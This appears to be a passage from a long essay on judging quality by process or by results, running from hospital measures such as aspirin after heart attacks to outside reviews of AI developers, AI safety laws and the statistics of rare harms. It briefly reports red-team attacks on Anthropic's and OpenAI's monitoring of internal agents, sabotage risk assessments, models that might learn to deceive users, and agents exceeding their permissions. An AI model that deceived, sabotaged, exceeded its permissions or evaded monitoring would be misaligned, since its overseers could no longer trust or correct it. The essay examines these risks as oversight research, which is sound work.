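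A Harvard team led by Ashish Jha analysed much the same measures and described the results more positively. High-scoring hospitals had 7% to 15% lower odds of death for each of the three conditions, according to the Commonwealth Fund (2007), a foundation that works on health policy. If one patient in ten dies, that means between 0.6 and 1.4 fewer deaths per hundred patients. This range overlaps with what Werner and Bradlow found for heart attacks, so the two teams disagree partly about whether to call such a difference small.

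Michael Rapp, the Medicare official in charge of quality measurement, replied that researchers would probably have found larger differences if they had examined all 22 measures instead of ten, according to California Healthline's *Hospital Mortality Rates Differ Little Despite Rankings*. He may be right, but that depends on whether the other measures were more closely tied to survival than the first ten.

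Later Dutch data are less encouraging. *On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators* (Salampessy, Portrait and colleagues, 2021) tested whether hospitals with better structure and process scores had better outcomes in the same year. It used figures on breast cancer, bowel cancer and hip replacement that hospitals had to publish between 2011 and 2018. Only 27 of the 204 comparisons were statistically significant, 16 in the expected direction and 11 in the opposite one. About ten would be significant by chance if none of the indicators were related. Averaging the scores over several years gave no consistent pattern, and neither did following the same hospitals over time.

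These results are strong evidence against using the published indicators to choose a hospital, but they are a poor test of well-proven steps. Only two of the seven process indicators, both about antibiotics in hip replacement, had the highest grade of evidence. Another was the share of hip patients with complete information in a national register, which seems unlikely to prevent infections. Salampessy and colleagues repeated the analysis with the best-supported indicators and found no clearer pattern, but most of those indicators were counts of operations, which measure structure rather than process.

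Publishing the scores did not help patients much either. Reason's *Medicare's Public Reporting Initiative Fails to Reduce Mortality* describes a study of mortality after hospitals had to report to Hospital Compare. It fell, but mostly no faster than it had been falling before.

### How a proven step can leave no trace

This does not show that aspirin is useless. The sociologist William McAuliffe explained why long before these studies appeared. In 1974 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, declared that quality "should be measured by results", and one member of its committee dissented. *Measuring the Quality of Medical Care* (McAuliffe, 1979) examined the arguments on both sides and the data behind them.

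McAuliffe pointed out that researchers randomise patients in trials because so many other things affect recovery. Comparisons between hospitals don't control for those things, so a treatment that works can show no correlation with outcomes across hospitals, or even a negative one. Rubin and colleagues describe how this happens with asthma, where the sickest patients may receive the most care and still do worst. Outcomes can also affect process scores. Salampessy and colleagues give the example of a hospital that responds to a high infection rate by following its guidelines more strictly, which raises its process scores.

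If a sound trial has shown that a step helps, the step doesn't need further proof from hospital comparisons. Salampessy and colleagues agree that their results do not refute the trials. A trial can show whether aspirin will help a patient who has just had a heart attack, but aspirin is only a small part of the overall care that someone choosing between two hospitals wants to compare.

Differences in procedure explain especially little of the difference in outcomes when nearly every hospital already does well. McAuliffe noted that many of the early studies had little or no variation in process, in outcomes or in both, which makes a correlation hard to find. Suppose that aspirin prevents two deaths for every hundred patients who get it, and that two hospitals each have 200 eligible patients a year. A hospital that gives aspirin to 95% of them treats 20 more people than one that gives it to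 85%, and so prevents 0.4 more deaths a year. That difference would be too small to distinguish from chance, even though the drug would be saving almost four lives a year at the better hospital. When most hospitals score near the maximum, the measure stops distinguishing between them because the step has become routine, which is good for patients.

McAuliffe also objected to treating a weak correlation as a small effect. In one set of data on ulcer patients, 64.3% of those whose care met selected standards were free of symptoms at follow-up, compared with 23.9% of the others. The researcher who collected the data had called the correlation, 0.40, weak. McAuliffe chose the outcome measures that seemed most valid, and others in the same research showed less impact. The patients were not randomised either, so the gap may exaggerate what good care achieved. But McAuliffe is right that a weak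 correlation can accompany a large effect, so a hospital cannot work out from Bradley and colleagues' 6.0% alone how many lives better care would save. The objection applies less to Werner and Bradlow, who reported the difference in deaths directly.

### Measured steps and unmeasured ones

In a later study, *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care*, Werner, Bradlow and Asch (2008) used the trials behind each measure to estimate how much mortality would differ between hospitals if the measured steps were the only cause. They report that, for most of the heart attack measures, the actual differences in one-year mortality were about three times as large. The differences were small, but aspirin and the other drugs could not fully explain them.

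The likely explanation is that hospitals that remember to give aspirin also do other things well. McAuliffe had already relied on the same tendency in individual doctors to argue that a reviewer who sees only which tests a doctor orders may not miss much. If so, a few measured steps can indicate how well many unmeasured ones are done.

How well a hospital's performance on one step predicts its performance on another depends on the steps. Bradley and colleagues found moderately strong correlations, of at least 0.40, between the measures for different heart drugs. The drug measures were less closely related to advice on smoking and to the speed of treatment. Lilford and colleagues found no correlation between standards in the maternity units they studied. A good score is therefore some evidence that a hospital does similar things well, but it would be rash to infer from good prescribing that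 it also acts quickly in an emergency.

As with surgical volume, a score that helps a patient choose a hospital may be less useful for improving one. A manager who orders the staff to raise the aspirin score will get more patients treated with aspirin, but not necessarily a better-run hospital. Werner and colleagues raised this doubt about paying hospitals for high scores. Patients would still benefit directly from the aspirin, but the hospital might not gain the other two thirds of the difference.

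### Outcomes have to earn trust too

All of these studies use mortality as the standard for judging process scores. McAuliffe thought this gave outcomes too much weight. An assessment is meant to determine whether care was acceptable, but a patient can die even when doctors do everything right, or recover after bad treatment. Outcomes are therefore less direct evidence about care than process measures are.

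McAuliffe also had data showing that outcomes can be poor measures of quality. In one study of surgery, the characteristics of surgeons and hospitals together explained at most 1% of the variation in outcomes, while the characteristics of patients explained up to 44%. In another study, the correlation between ratings based on patients' symptoms and ratings based on their activity levels was only 0.19, and neither was closely related to physical evidence of disease. If outcomes are this weakly related to each other, even a very good process measure could not correlate strongly with all of them.

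In nine published studies of the link between process and outcomes, McAuliffe found four with significant positive correlations, two with mixed results and three with none. The best-designed studies were among the positive ones, but most of the studies had serious flaws. McAuliffe concluded that neither kind of measure had been shown to be better. In practice, reviewers who started from outcomes also had to look at process to find out why a patient had done badly.

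This is a convincing reply to people who think that results are sufficient evidence on their own. But it applies only to steps already proven to work, and McAuliffe acknowledged that doctors had relatively little scientific evidence on whether their procedures worked. An unproven step needs research on the step itself. Measuring outcomes without controls can't show whether it works, for the same reason that hospital comparisons can't overturn a trial.

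### Targets without good evidence

By 2015 far more money depended on such measures. Medicare planned to link 85% of its traditional payments to quality or value by 2016. In *Care that Matters*, Saver, Martin and colleagues (2015) objected that many of the measures had little evidence to support them and that some led to worse care. Most of the nine authors were family medicine specialists at the University of Massachusetts, and they described what they had seen in their own practices.

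One target encouraged doctors to test diabetic patients for early signs of kidney damage, even those already taking drugs that protect the kidneys. Another led doctors to order stool tests for bowel cancer for people who had had a colonoscopy within the past ten years, because a previous insurer had paid for the colonoscopy and the current one did not count it. In cases like these, a doctor who sensibly skipped the pointless test would score worse than one who ordered it.

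Cut-off points cause a different problem. If the target for systolic blood pressure is below 140, a doctor gets credit for lowering a healthy patient's from 141 to 139, but none for lowering a heart attack survivor's from 180 to 155, which matters much more. Blood pressure is an early outcome rather than a step in care, but the problem is similar because the score doesn't reflect how much good the doctor has done. Waiting-time and antibiotic targets have given hospitals comparable reasons to focus on meeting the target instead of on the patient's needs.

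Saver and colleagues want anyone who attaches money or publicity to a measure to show robust evidence that the measure improves health in varied settings, and to estimate its benefits, its harms and the time needed to collect the data. This is stricter than McAuliffe's position because a successful trial of the treatment would not be enough. They argue that trial results often fail to carry over to ordinary practice.

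Both positions seem right about different things. A good trial can establish that a treatment works, and a weak correlation across hospitals doesn't refute that. But the trial doesn't show that a ticked box on a form records the same treatment, given with the same care to the same sort of patient. The printed advice to smokers failed on this point. Researchers might check what a ticked box records by observing a sample of real consultations, or by running a trial in which only some clinics adopt the measure, since another comparison of hospitals' death rates would not settle the question.

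Saver and colleagues do not fully meet their own standard. Their alternative measures include home visits, checks of patients' medicines at home after they leave hospital, and whether people can chew comfortably. They recommend these partly for their face validity, meaning that the measures seem obviously relevant to health. McAuliffe distrusted that argument when people used it to support death rates as a measure, and it is no safer here, because someone still has to find out whether home visits, for example, help patients.

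The review *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, which covers research from 2000 to 2020, found it unclear whether process measures lead to better outcomes, and suggests that this probably depends on whether the measures are evidence-based. *Assessing the quality of care*, a 1995 editorial, said more firmly that a process measure is a valuable indicator only when research supports the process. An overseer therefore has good reason to judge a procedure when separate evidence ties it to results. Giving aspirin after a heart attack meets this condition because evidence from outside the hospitals under review shows its benefit, but writing a sentence about smoking on a discharge summary does not. Helping people to stop smoking does a great deal of good, but the sentence alone isn't evidence that a hospital has done so.

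## Reviewing how AI developers work

Hospitals count how often their staff give aspirin after a heart attack because trials have shown that it saves lives. AI safety procedures generally haven't been tested in such trials. Outsiders review these procedures anyway, partly because a company's habits affect every model it makes, and partly because some dangers, such as the theft of a model, don't show up in tests of the model.

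### What reviewers look at

A reviewer can start with a company's safety framework, which commits the company to certain actions, and check whether it took them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. That is specific enough for an outsider to disagree with the company about whether it has met the threshold.

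Companies apply such general rules to particular models in risk reports. In one from the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic also applied this conclusion to future models within a stated scope. Such a report is in effect a safety case. A reviewer has to check the scope as carefully as the evidence, because the argument may not hold for a later model even if it is right about these two.

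Companies often release a model in stages, first to their own staff, then to selected customers and finally to the public. A reviewer would ask what evidence the company had at each stage and who could have blocked the release. The internal stage is easy to overlook. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before they are released to the public, so testing them only just before then is not enough.

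Security is about who could copy a model or a secret research method, and whether the company would notice a dishonest employee. Internal monitoring means watching what AI agents do on the company's own computers. Reviewers can test these defences by attacking them. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, also found weaknesses in its monitoring. Attacking the defences tests them better than reading a policy document does, though it can't show that the attackers found every weakness.

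Whistleblower channels are harder to test. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, asked Anthropic about whistleblowing policies in a survey. A company can answer such questions accurately and still have employees who are afraid to use the policy. Reviewers would learn more from knowing how many people had reported a concern, what the company did about it, and whether those people still work there.

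### From evidence to verdict

AI developers hold much of the evidence about their procedures internally, so reviewers have to ask for it. Before judging Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) obtained five passages that the company had removed from the public version, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR also reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, where the fear is that AI will speed up its own development faster than people can keep it safe. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see: internal tests of how well its models did AI research, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the models. METR had seen some of this evidence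 through other work with the company. For each of the report's major claims, METR checked, among other things, whether Anthropic had provided enough information to support it.

METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Much of the problem was the staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated estimates in similar surveys. The report's argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

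This verdict meant that the report gave readers no good reason to accept Anthropic's conclusion. It did not show that the models were dangerous, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

Anthropic's next report, in August, covered the same subject, and this time METR could compare the public version with a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

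The figure of 1.97 was just below the threshold of two in Anthropic's own framework, but readers of the public version could not have known how close the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). An overseer with only the public report would have had little chance of catching the understatement.

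### What METR saw and what it could publish

The review of the August report was part of a larger investigation. Reviewers sometimes have much less to work with. For its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

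METR's staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

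METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

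METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. But Chan and Huamani report reasons the estimate could be too high. Benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic may also have underestimated its earlier progress, which would make the recent improvement look larger. METR's staff did not entirely agree with one another.

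At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to worry about, so METR's reasons for settling on two matter a great deal, but readers can't fully check them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster.

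That is a sensible reason for secrecy, particularly if faster progress is the danger, but a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason, and the public could not tell the difference. As a partial remedy, METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it showed.

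Anthropic also controlled what METR could investigate. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

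The investigation was relevant to a real decision. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. After reading METR's report, Cotra, who had not worked on it or seen the redacted evidence, wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR's report may not have influenced the change, but it gave outsiders an independent estimate to compare with the company's account.

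Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the arrangement with METR as employee-like access. It says that evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. These steps are to Anthropic's credit, but it can withdraw any access it grants voluntarily.

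### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company:

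- sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and tests for them
- decides whether its safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- uses outside assessors
- protects unreleased models from theft
- manages the risk that a model in internal use will evade oversight.

The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

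SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. Companies may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed, justify the removal, and keep the full version for five years. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

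The law does not set a company's thresholds or define how much risk is too much, so a company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it faithfully. The company must also describe how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to hire any.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It too will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. They will have less time to report serious incidents than in California, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million.

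Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day and is broadly similar, but it also requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this as the first such requirement in any state (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). METR's experience suggests that the value of these audits will depend on what the auditors can see and publish. An auditor who only checked whether a company had followed its own framework would not object if that framework were weak.

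In Europe, the main document is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the binding AI Act, which companies that don't sign have to show some other way. The code's safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

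Companies that sign this chapter promise to write a framework, decide in advance which risks they will accept, and protect their models from theft. They also promise to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, generally before release, and not to retaliate against workers who share concerns with the authorities. They must use independent evaluators as well as their own, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Since August 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

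All four sets of rules leave much of the content to the developers. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to begin this way. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, like the hospitals' printed advice to smokers. Broad principles suit a subject where the risks are poorly understood and developers know more than regulators. But Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so they want regulators and third parties to watch closely how companies apply the principles. They expect the rules to become more specific over time. Without close oversight, a law based on principles would let developers judge their own compliance, and until 2028 the American laws will rely heavily on documents that the companies write.

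### The case for regulating companies

SB 53 uses model size to decide which developers it covers, and company size to decide which of them have the heaviest duties. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published nearly three months before SB 53 became law, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that regulation should mainly target the company. Their argument is about rules meant to prevent severe harm from the most advanced AI, and they don't rule out other laws for other problems.

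One argument for reviewing how AI developers work is that much of the danger isn't a property of any one model. A company could let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. It could run dozens of small models together and get something as dangerous as a large one. It could also combine a capable model that lacks secret information about biological weapons with a weaker one that has it. Rules about individual models would not cover some of these dangers at all.

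They add that the amount of computing power used in training, the usual test for which models to regulate, is a poor guide to danger. A Californian bill from 2024, SB 1047, would have used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and a later amendment limited it to models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train. The governor vetoed the bill that September, the same month that OpenAI introduced o1, which improved its answers by spending longer on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, was better at programming and mathematics than many leading models, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. Both models are long out of date, but developers still use the method. Goemans and colleagues' later examples of weaker models catching up with extra computing time support the same point.

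Computing power is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the power it used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat a training run that failed. If a model keeps learning after release, all its computing might count as training. And if a regulated model invents a more efficient design, it is unclear whether the rules should cover a new model just because it uses that design. A law could settle each question, but states might settle them differently, and companies would have an incentive to keep their models just under the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models would exceed it.

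A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts still disagree about which abilities matter and how to measure them. Such a law would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would trigger regulation. This seems to me a serious problem, because the public depends heavily on developers for information about these abilities.

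Regulating uses has other drawbacks. If a model learns to deceive people during training, the hospital or bank that later uses it will have little chance of detecting this, and may be among the victims. Rules about uses can also apply widely. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI had a material effect on someone's access to jobs or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the bill might have covered a company that merely advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

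Companies, by contrast, are few and change slowly. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, and suggest covering those that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare these firms to banks. A bank's failures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because its maker gets careless. AI that hundreds of millions of people use through a company's servers is more like the financial product, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring.

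This approach also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, so a law that required a report on each new one would have to specify how much adjustment makes a model new. A law about companies could instead require a report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies, plus an extra report before an especially risky decision.

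The argument against relying on computing power alone is convincing. The argument for using spending instead is weaker, because spending is also only a rough guide to danger, and an efficient developer might build something dangerous for less than $1 billion. A spending test does have an advantage over SB 53's revenue test, which could exempt a company from the heaviest duties if it has billions from investors but nothing yet to sell. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that combining a threshold for models with duties for the whole company, which is roughly what SB 53 does, would be a sensible intermediate step.

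### Who escapes, and what paperwork can hide

A large developer might try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about this, because courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and so few firms work at the frontier that the split would be obvious.

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about developers that really are small. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a law that covers only the largest companies will miss many of the models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Openly downloadable models are even harder to control, because people with their own copies can remove the safeguards and the developer can't monitor how they use them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer. They think society would need to invest heavily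 in protecting critical infrastructure, and that the largest developers would still need their own rules because the newest risks would appear there first. That is a reasonable argument for regulating large companies, but it doesn't show that the law should cover only them.

A company can also follow good procedures and still misjudge how dangerous its system is. An inspector who only confirmed that OpenAI had arranged outside testing of GPT-6.2 Astra would not have learned of the weakness that SecureBio found in that testing.

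Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal allows such tests, since a law that applies to companies can still require them to examine their models. Whether such a law would catch a dangerous system depends on its specific requirements, which they deliberately leave open. Their options range from publishing information to the constant inspections that nuclear power plants face.

### Evidence that procedures reduce harm

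There seems to be no published study showing that AI companies with safety frameworks, safety cases, staged releases or whistleblower channels cause less harm than companies without them. These measures may still work, but they are hard to test. Werner and Bradlow could compare thousands of hospitals, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, many of which adopted similar procedures at around the same time, and the catastrophes they most want to prevent have hardly ever happened.

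The existing evidence concerns intermediate results. Outside testing led OpenAI to fix a weakness before releasing the model to the public. Attacks on monitoring systems revealed weaknesses that the companies could then fix. METR's review gave the public a more accurate picture of how fast Anthropic was progressing. These are good reasons to continue all three practices, but nobody knows how much harm they prevented.

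Researchers could learn more without waiting for a catastrophe. A company could plant simulated thefts or misbehaving agents and record how often its monitoring detected them, as some security teams already do with fake phishing emails. It could also randomly assign some internal projects to a stricter review and count how often agents in each group exceeded their permissions. Researchers would learn little about biological weapons from such a trial, but they could learn whether the stricter review prevented a kind of failure that already occurs.

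## How much data it takes to see a difference in results

A company that ran such a trial would need a lot of projects. Suppose that agents exceed their permissions in 2% of projects under the ordinary review and in 1% under the stricter one. The company would need about 2,300 projects in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Results vary by chance even when quality stays the same, so anyone who judges by results needs enough of them to tell a real difference from luck.

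### Two imaginary hospitals

To see how large this problem is for heart attacks, Mant and Hicks imagined two British hospitals that differ only in treatment. Each serves 300,000 people and admits 450 heart attack patients a year. Their patients are equally ill, ambulances are equally available, and both diagnose heart attacks the same way. Hospital A uses none of the four kinds of drug that trials had shown to save lives (aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors), and 30% of its patients die. If it gave them to every patient who could benefit, about 14% would die, a reduction of 74 deaths a year.

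Hospital B gives 31% of the treatment it could, and 25% of its patients die. It saves 22 more lives a year than hospital A. To detect the difference between the hospitals reliably, an inspector would need about three years of patients from each if they looked only at deaths, but 27 patients from each, or about three weeks' admissions, if they looked at which drugs patients received.

Death rates take a long time to reveal the difference between the hospitals because they vary so much by chance. Hospital A should expect 135 deaths a year, but in 19 years out of 20 the number would fall anywhere between about 116 and 154, so its death rate could be 26% one year and 34% the next with no change in care. Hospital B's rate would similarly range from 21% to 29%, and in some years it would be higher than hospital A's. The difference in treatment is 31 percentage points, but the difference in death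 rates is only five, because most patients would have had the same outcome at either hospital.

If hospital B's death rate were 29%, one point below hospital A's, one fewer patient in every hundred would die at hospital B. To tell the two hospitals apart, the inspector would need 73 years of data on deaths or four months of treatment records.

### The formula behind the three years

The standard formula for comparing two proportions is:

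n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of patients needed at each hospital, and p₁ and p₂ are the true death rates. The value of z₁ depends on how often the inspector will tolerate a false alarm, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call power, and is 0.84 for 80% power. The part in square brackets measures how much luck affects the two rates.

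For rates of 30% and 25%, the first part of the formula is (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.84. The brackets contain 0.21 + 0.1875, or 0.3975, and the squared difference is 0.0025. The formula therefore gives about 1,250 patients at each hospital, slightly fewer than the 1,350 each would admit in three years, the period covered by the hospital death rates that the Scottish Office had recently published.

Because the formula squares the difference, a difference one fifth as large takes about 25 times as many patients. Realistic comparisons therefore need many more patients than the imaginary one. In the earlier example of two hospitals that give aspirin to 95% and 85% of their 200 eligible patients a year, the death rates would differ by 0.2 points. If about one patient in ten dies, detecting that difference would take 350,000 patients at each hospital, or 1,750 years of data, while the difference in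 aspirin use would show within a year.

Even with enough patients for 80% power, one real difference in five goes undetected, and about five of every hundred pairs of identical hospitals would appear to differ.

Mant and Hicks acknowledged that their comparison was crude, and two of its assumptions make death rates look more useful than they are. They assumed perfect adjustment for how ill the patients were, which no real hospital comparison achieves, and that 30% of untreated patients die, the highest rate in the Scottish data. In the trials of aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs, only 11% of the patients in the comparison groups died. At that rate, full treatment would lower mortality by about 5 percentage points instead of 16, and an inspector would need roughly a year of data to distinguish a hospital that gave every treatment from one that gave none.

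Their other main simplification favours the treatment records. They counted only treatments proven to work, so they left out factors such as the skill of the cardiac arrest team and how well staff handle complications. If hospitals differ greatly in these, the difference will show up in deaths sooner than the calculation suggests.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

With a rare harm, an overseer may have no bad results to compare. A clean record still carries some information, and a simple calculation shows how much. If each use of a system independently has a probability p of causing harm, the probability of n uses without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, we look for the p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

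(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm after n uses without harm, is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety tests of AI models. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is about average in size. If a model answers none of them harmfully, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. That is useful evidence about a failure that might happen one time in fifty. But if the true rate is one in a thousand, the model still has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers. Kaur concludes that existing tests are large enough for common failures but far too small for rare ones.

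The best-known calculation of this kind comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND. It estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

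That was the easiest case, because it assumed a perfect record. The fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to show with 80% power that its death rate was 20% below that of human drivers. Injuries are around 70 times as common as deaths, so the same comparison for injuries would need only 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and recommended simulations, pilot studies and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in.

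Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objected that the RAND calculation relied on a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This hardly affects the 11-billion-mile figure, because the fleet would have about 99 fatal failures over that distance. It matters more for large improvements, such as cars 90% safer than human drivers. For those, the approximation gives only 70 million miles, which can't be right, since even a fleet with no fatal failures would need 275 million.

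Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, about two hundred times the distance Google's test fleet had driven itself by the time of the RAND report. The miles came from a ride service that was already open to the public. Kalra and Paddock were right about testing before release, but the data on injuries did not take centuries to collect.

### One model with millions of users

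Experience with a popular AI model accumulates much faster than experience with a fleet of cars. If a fault in ChatGPT harmed one in a million of the people who ask it about their health, there would be about 300 cases a week, while a doctor who made the same mistake at the same rate would probably never make it in a whole career. Someone would still have to report the ChatGPT cases and notice the connection between them.

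Scale also helps with small differences in common results. In the Kenyan trial of an AI assistant, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in one group and 2.0% in the other. Researchers would need about 81,000 patients in each group to tell two such rates apart reliably, but the trial had fewer than 10,000 in total. ChatGPT gets enough health users to fill both groups in less than six minutes. Finding out what happened to them afterwards would take longer, but the number of patients would no longer be the obstacle.

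So for harms that are reasonably common and easy to recognise, results are much better evidence about a widely used model than about a hospital. The hospital had too few patients to show a difference in results, but a developer with hundreds of millions of users doesn't have that problem.

### Copies that share their faults

The formulas so far assume that observations are independent, which is roughly true when different doctors treat different patients. But a chatbot's users all consult copies of the same model. If the model is wrong about one drug interaction, it may mislead everyone who asks about those two drugs, and a thousand correct answers about headaches are no evidence that it won't.

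Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information:

effective n = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the total number of observations and m is the number in each group of related ones. The correlation within groups, ρ, is the share of the total variation that lies between groups. It ranges from 0, when the groups make no difference, to 1, when all observations in a group are the same. The part in brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), researchers have 600 measurements, 20 from each patient, and ρ is 0.60. The design effect is 12.4, so the 600 measurements give about as much information as 48 independent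 ones.

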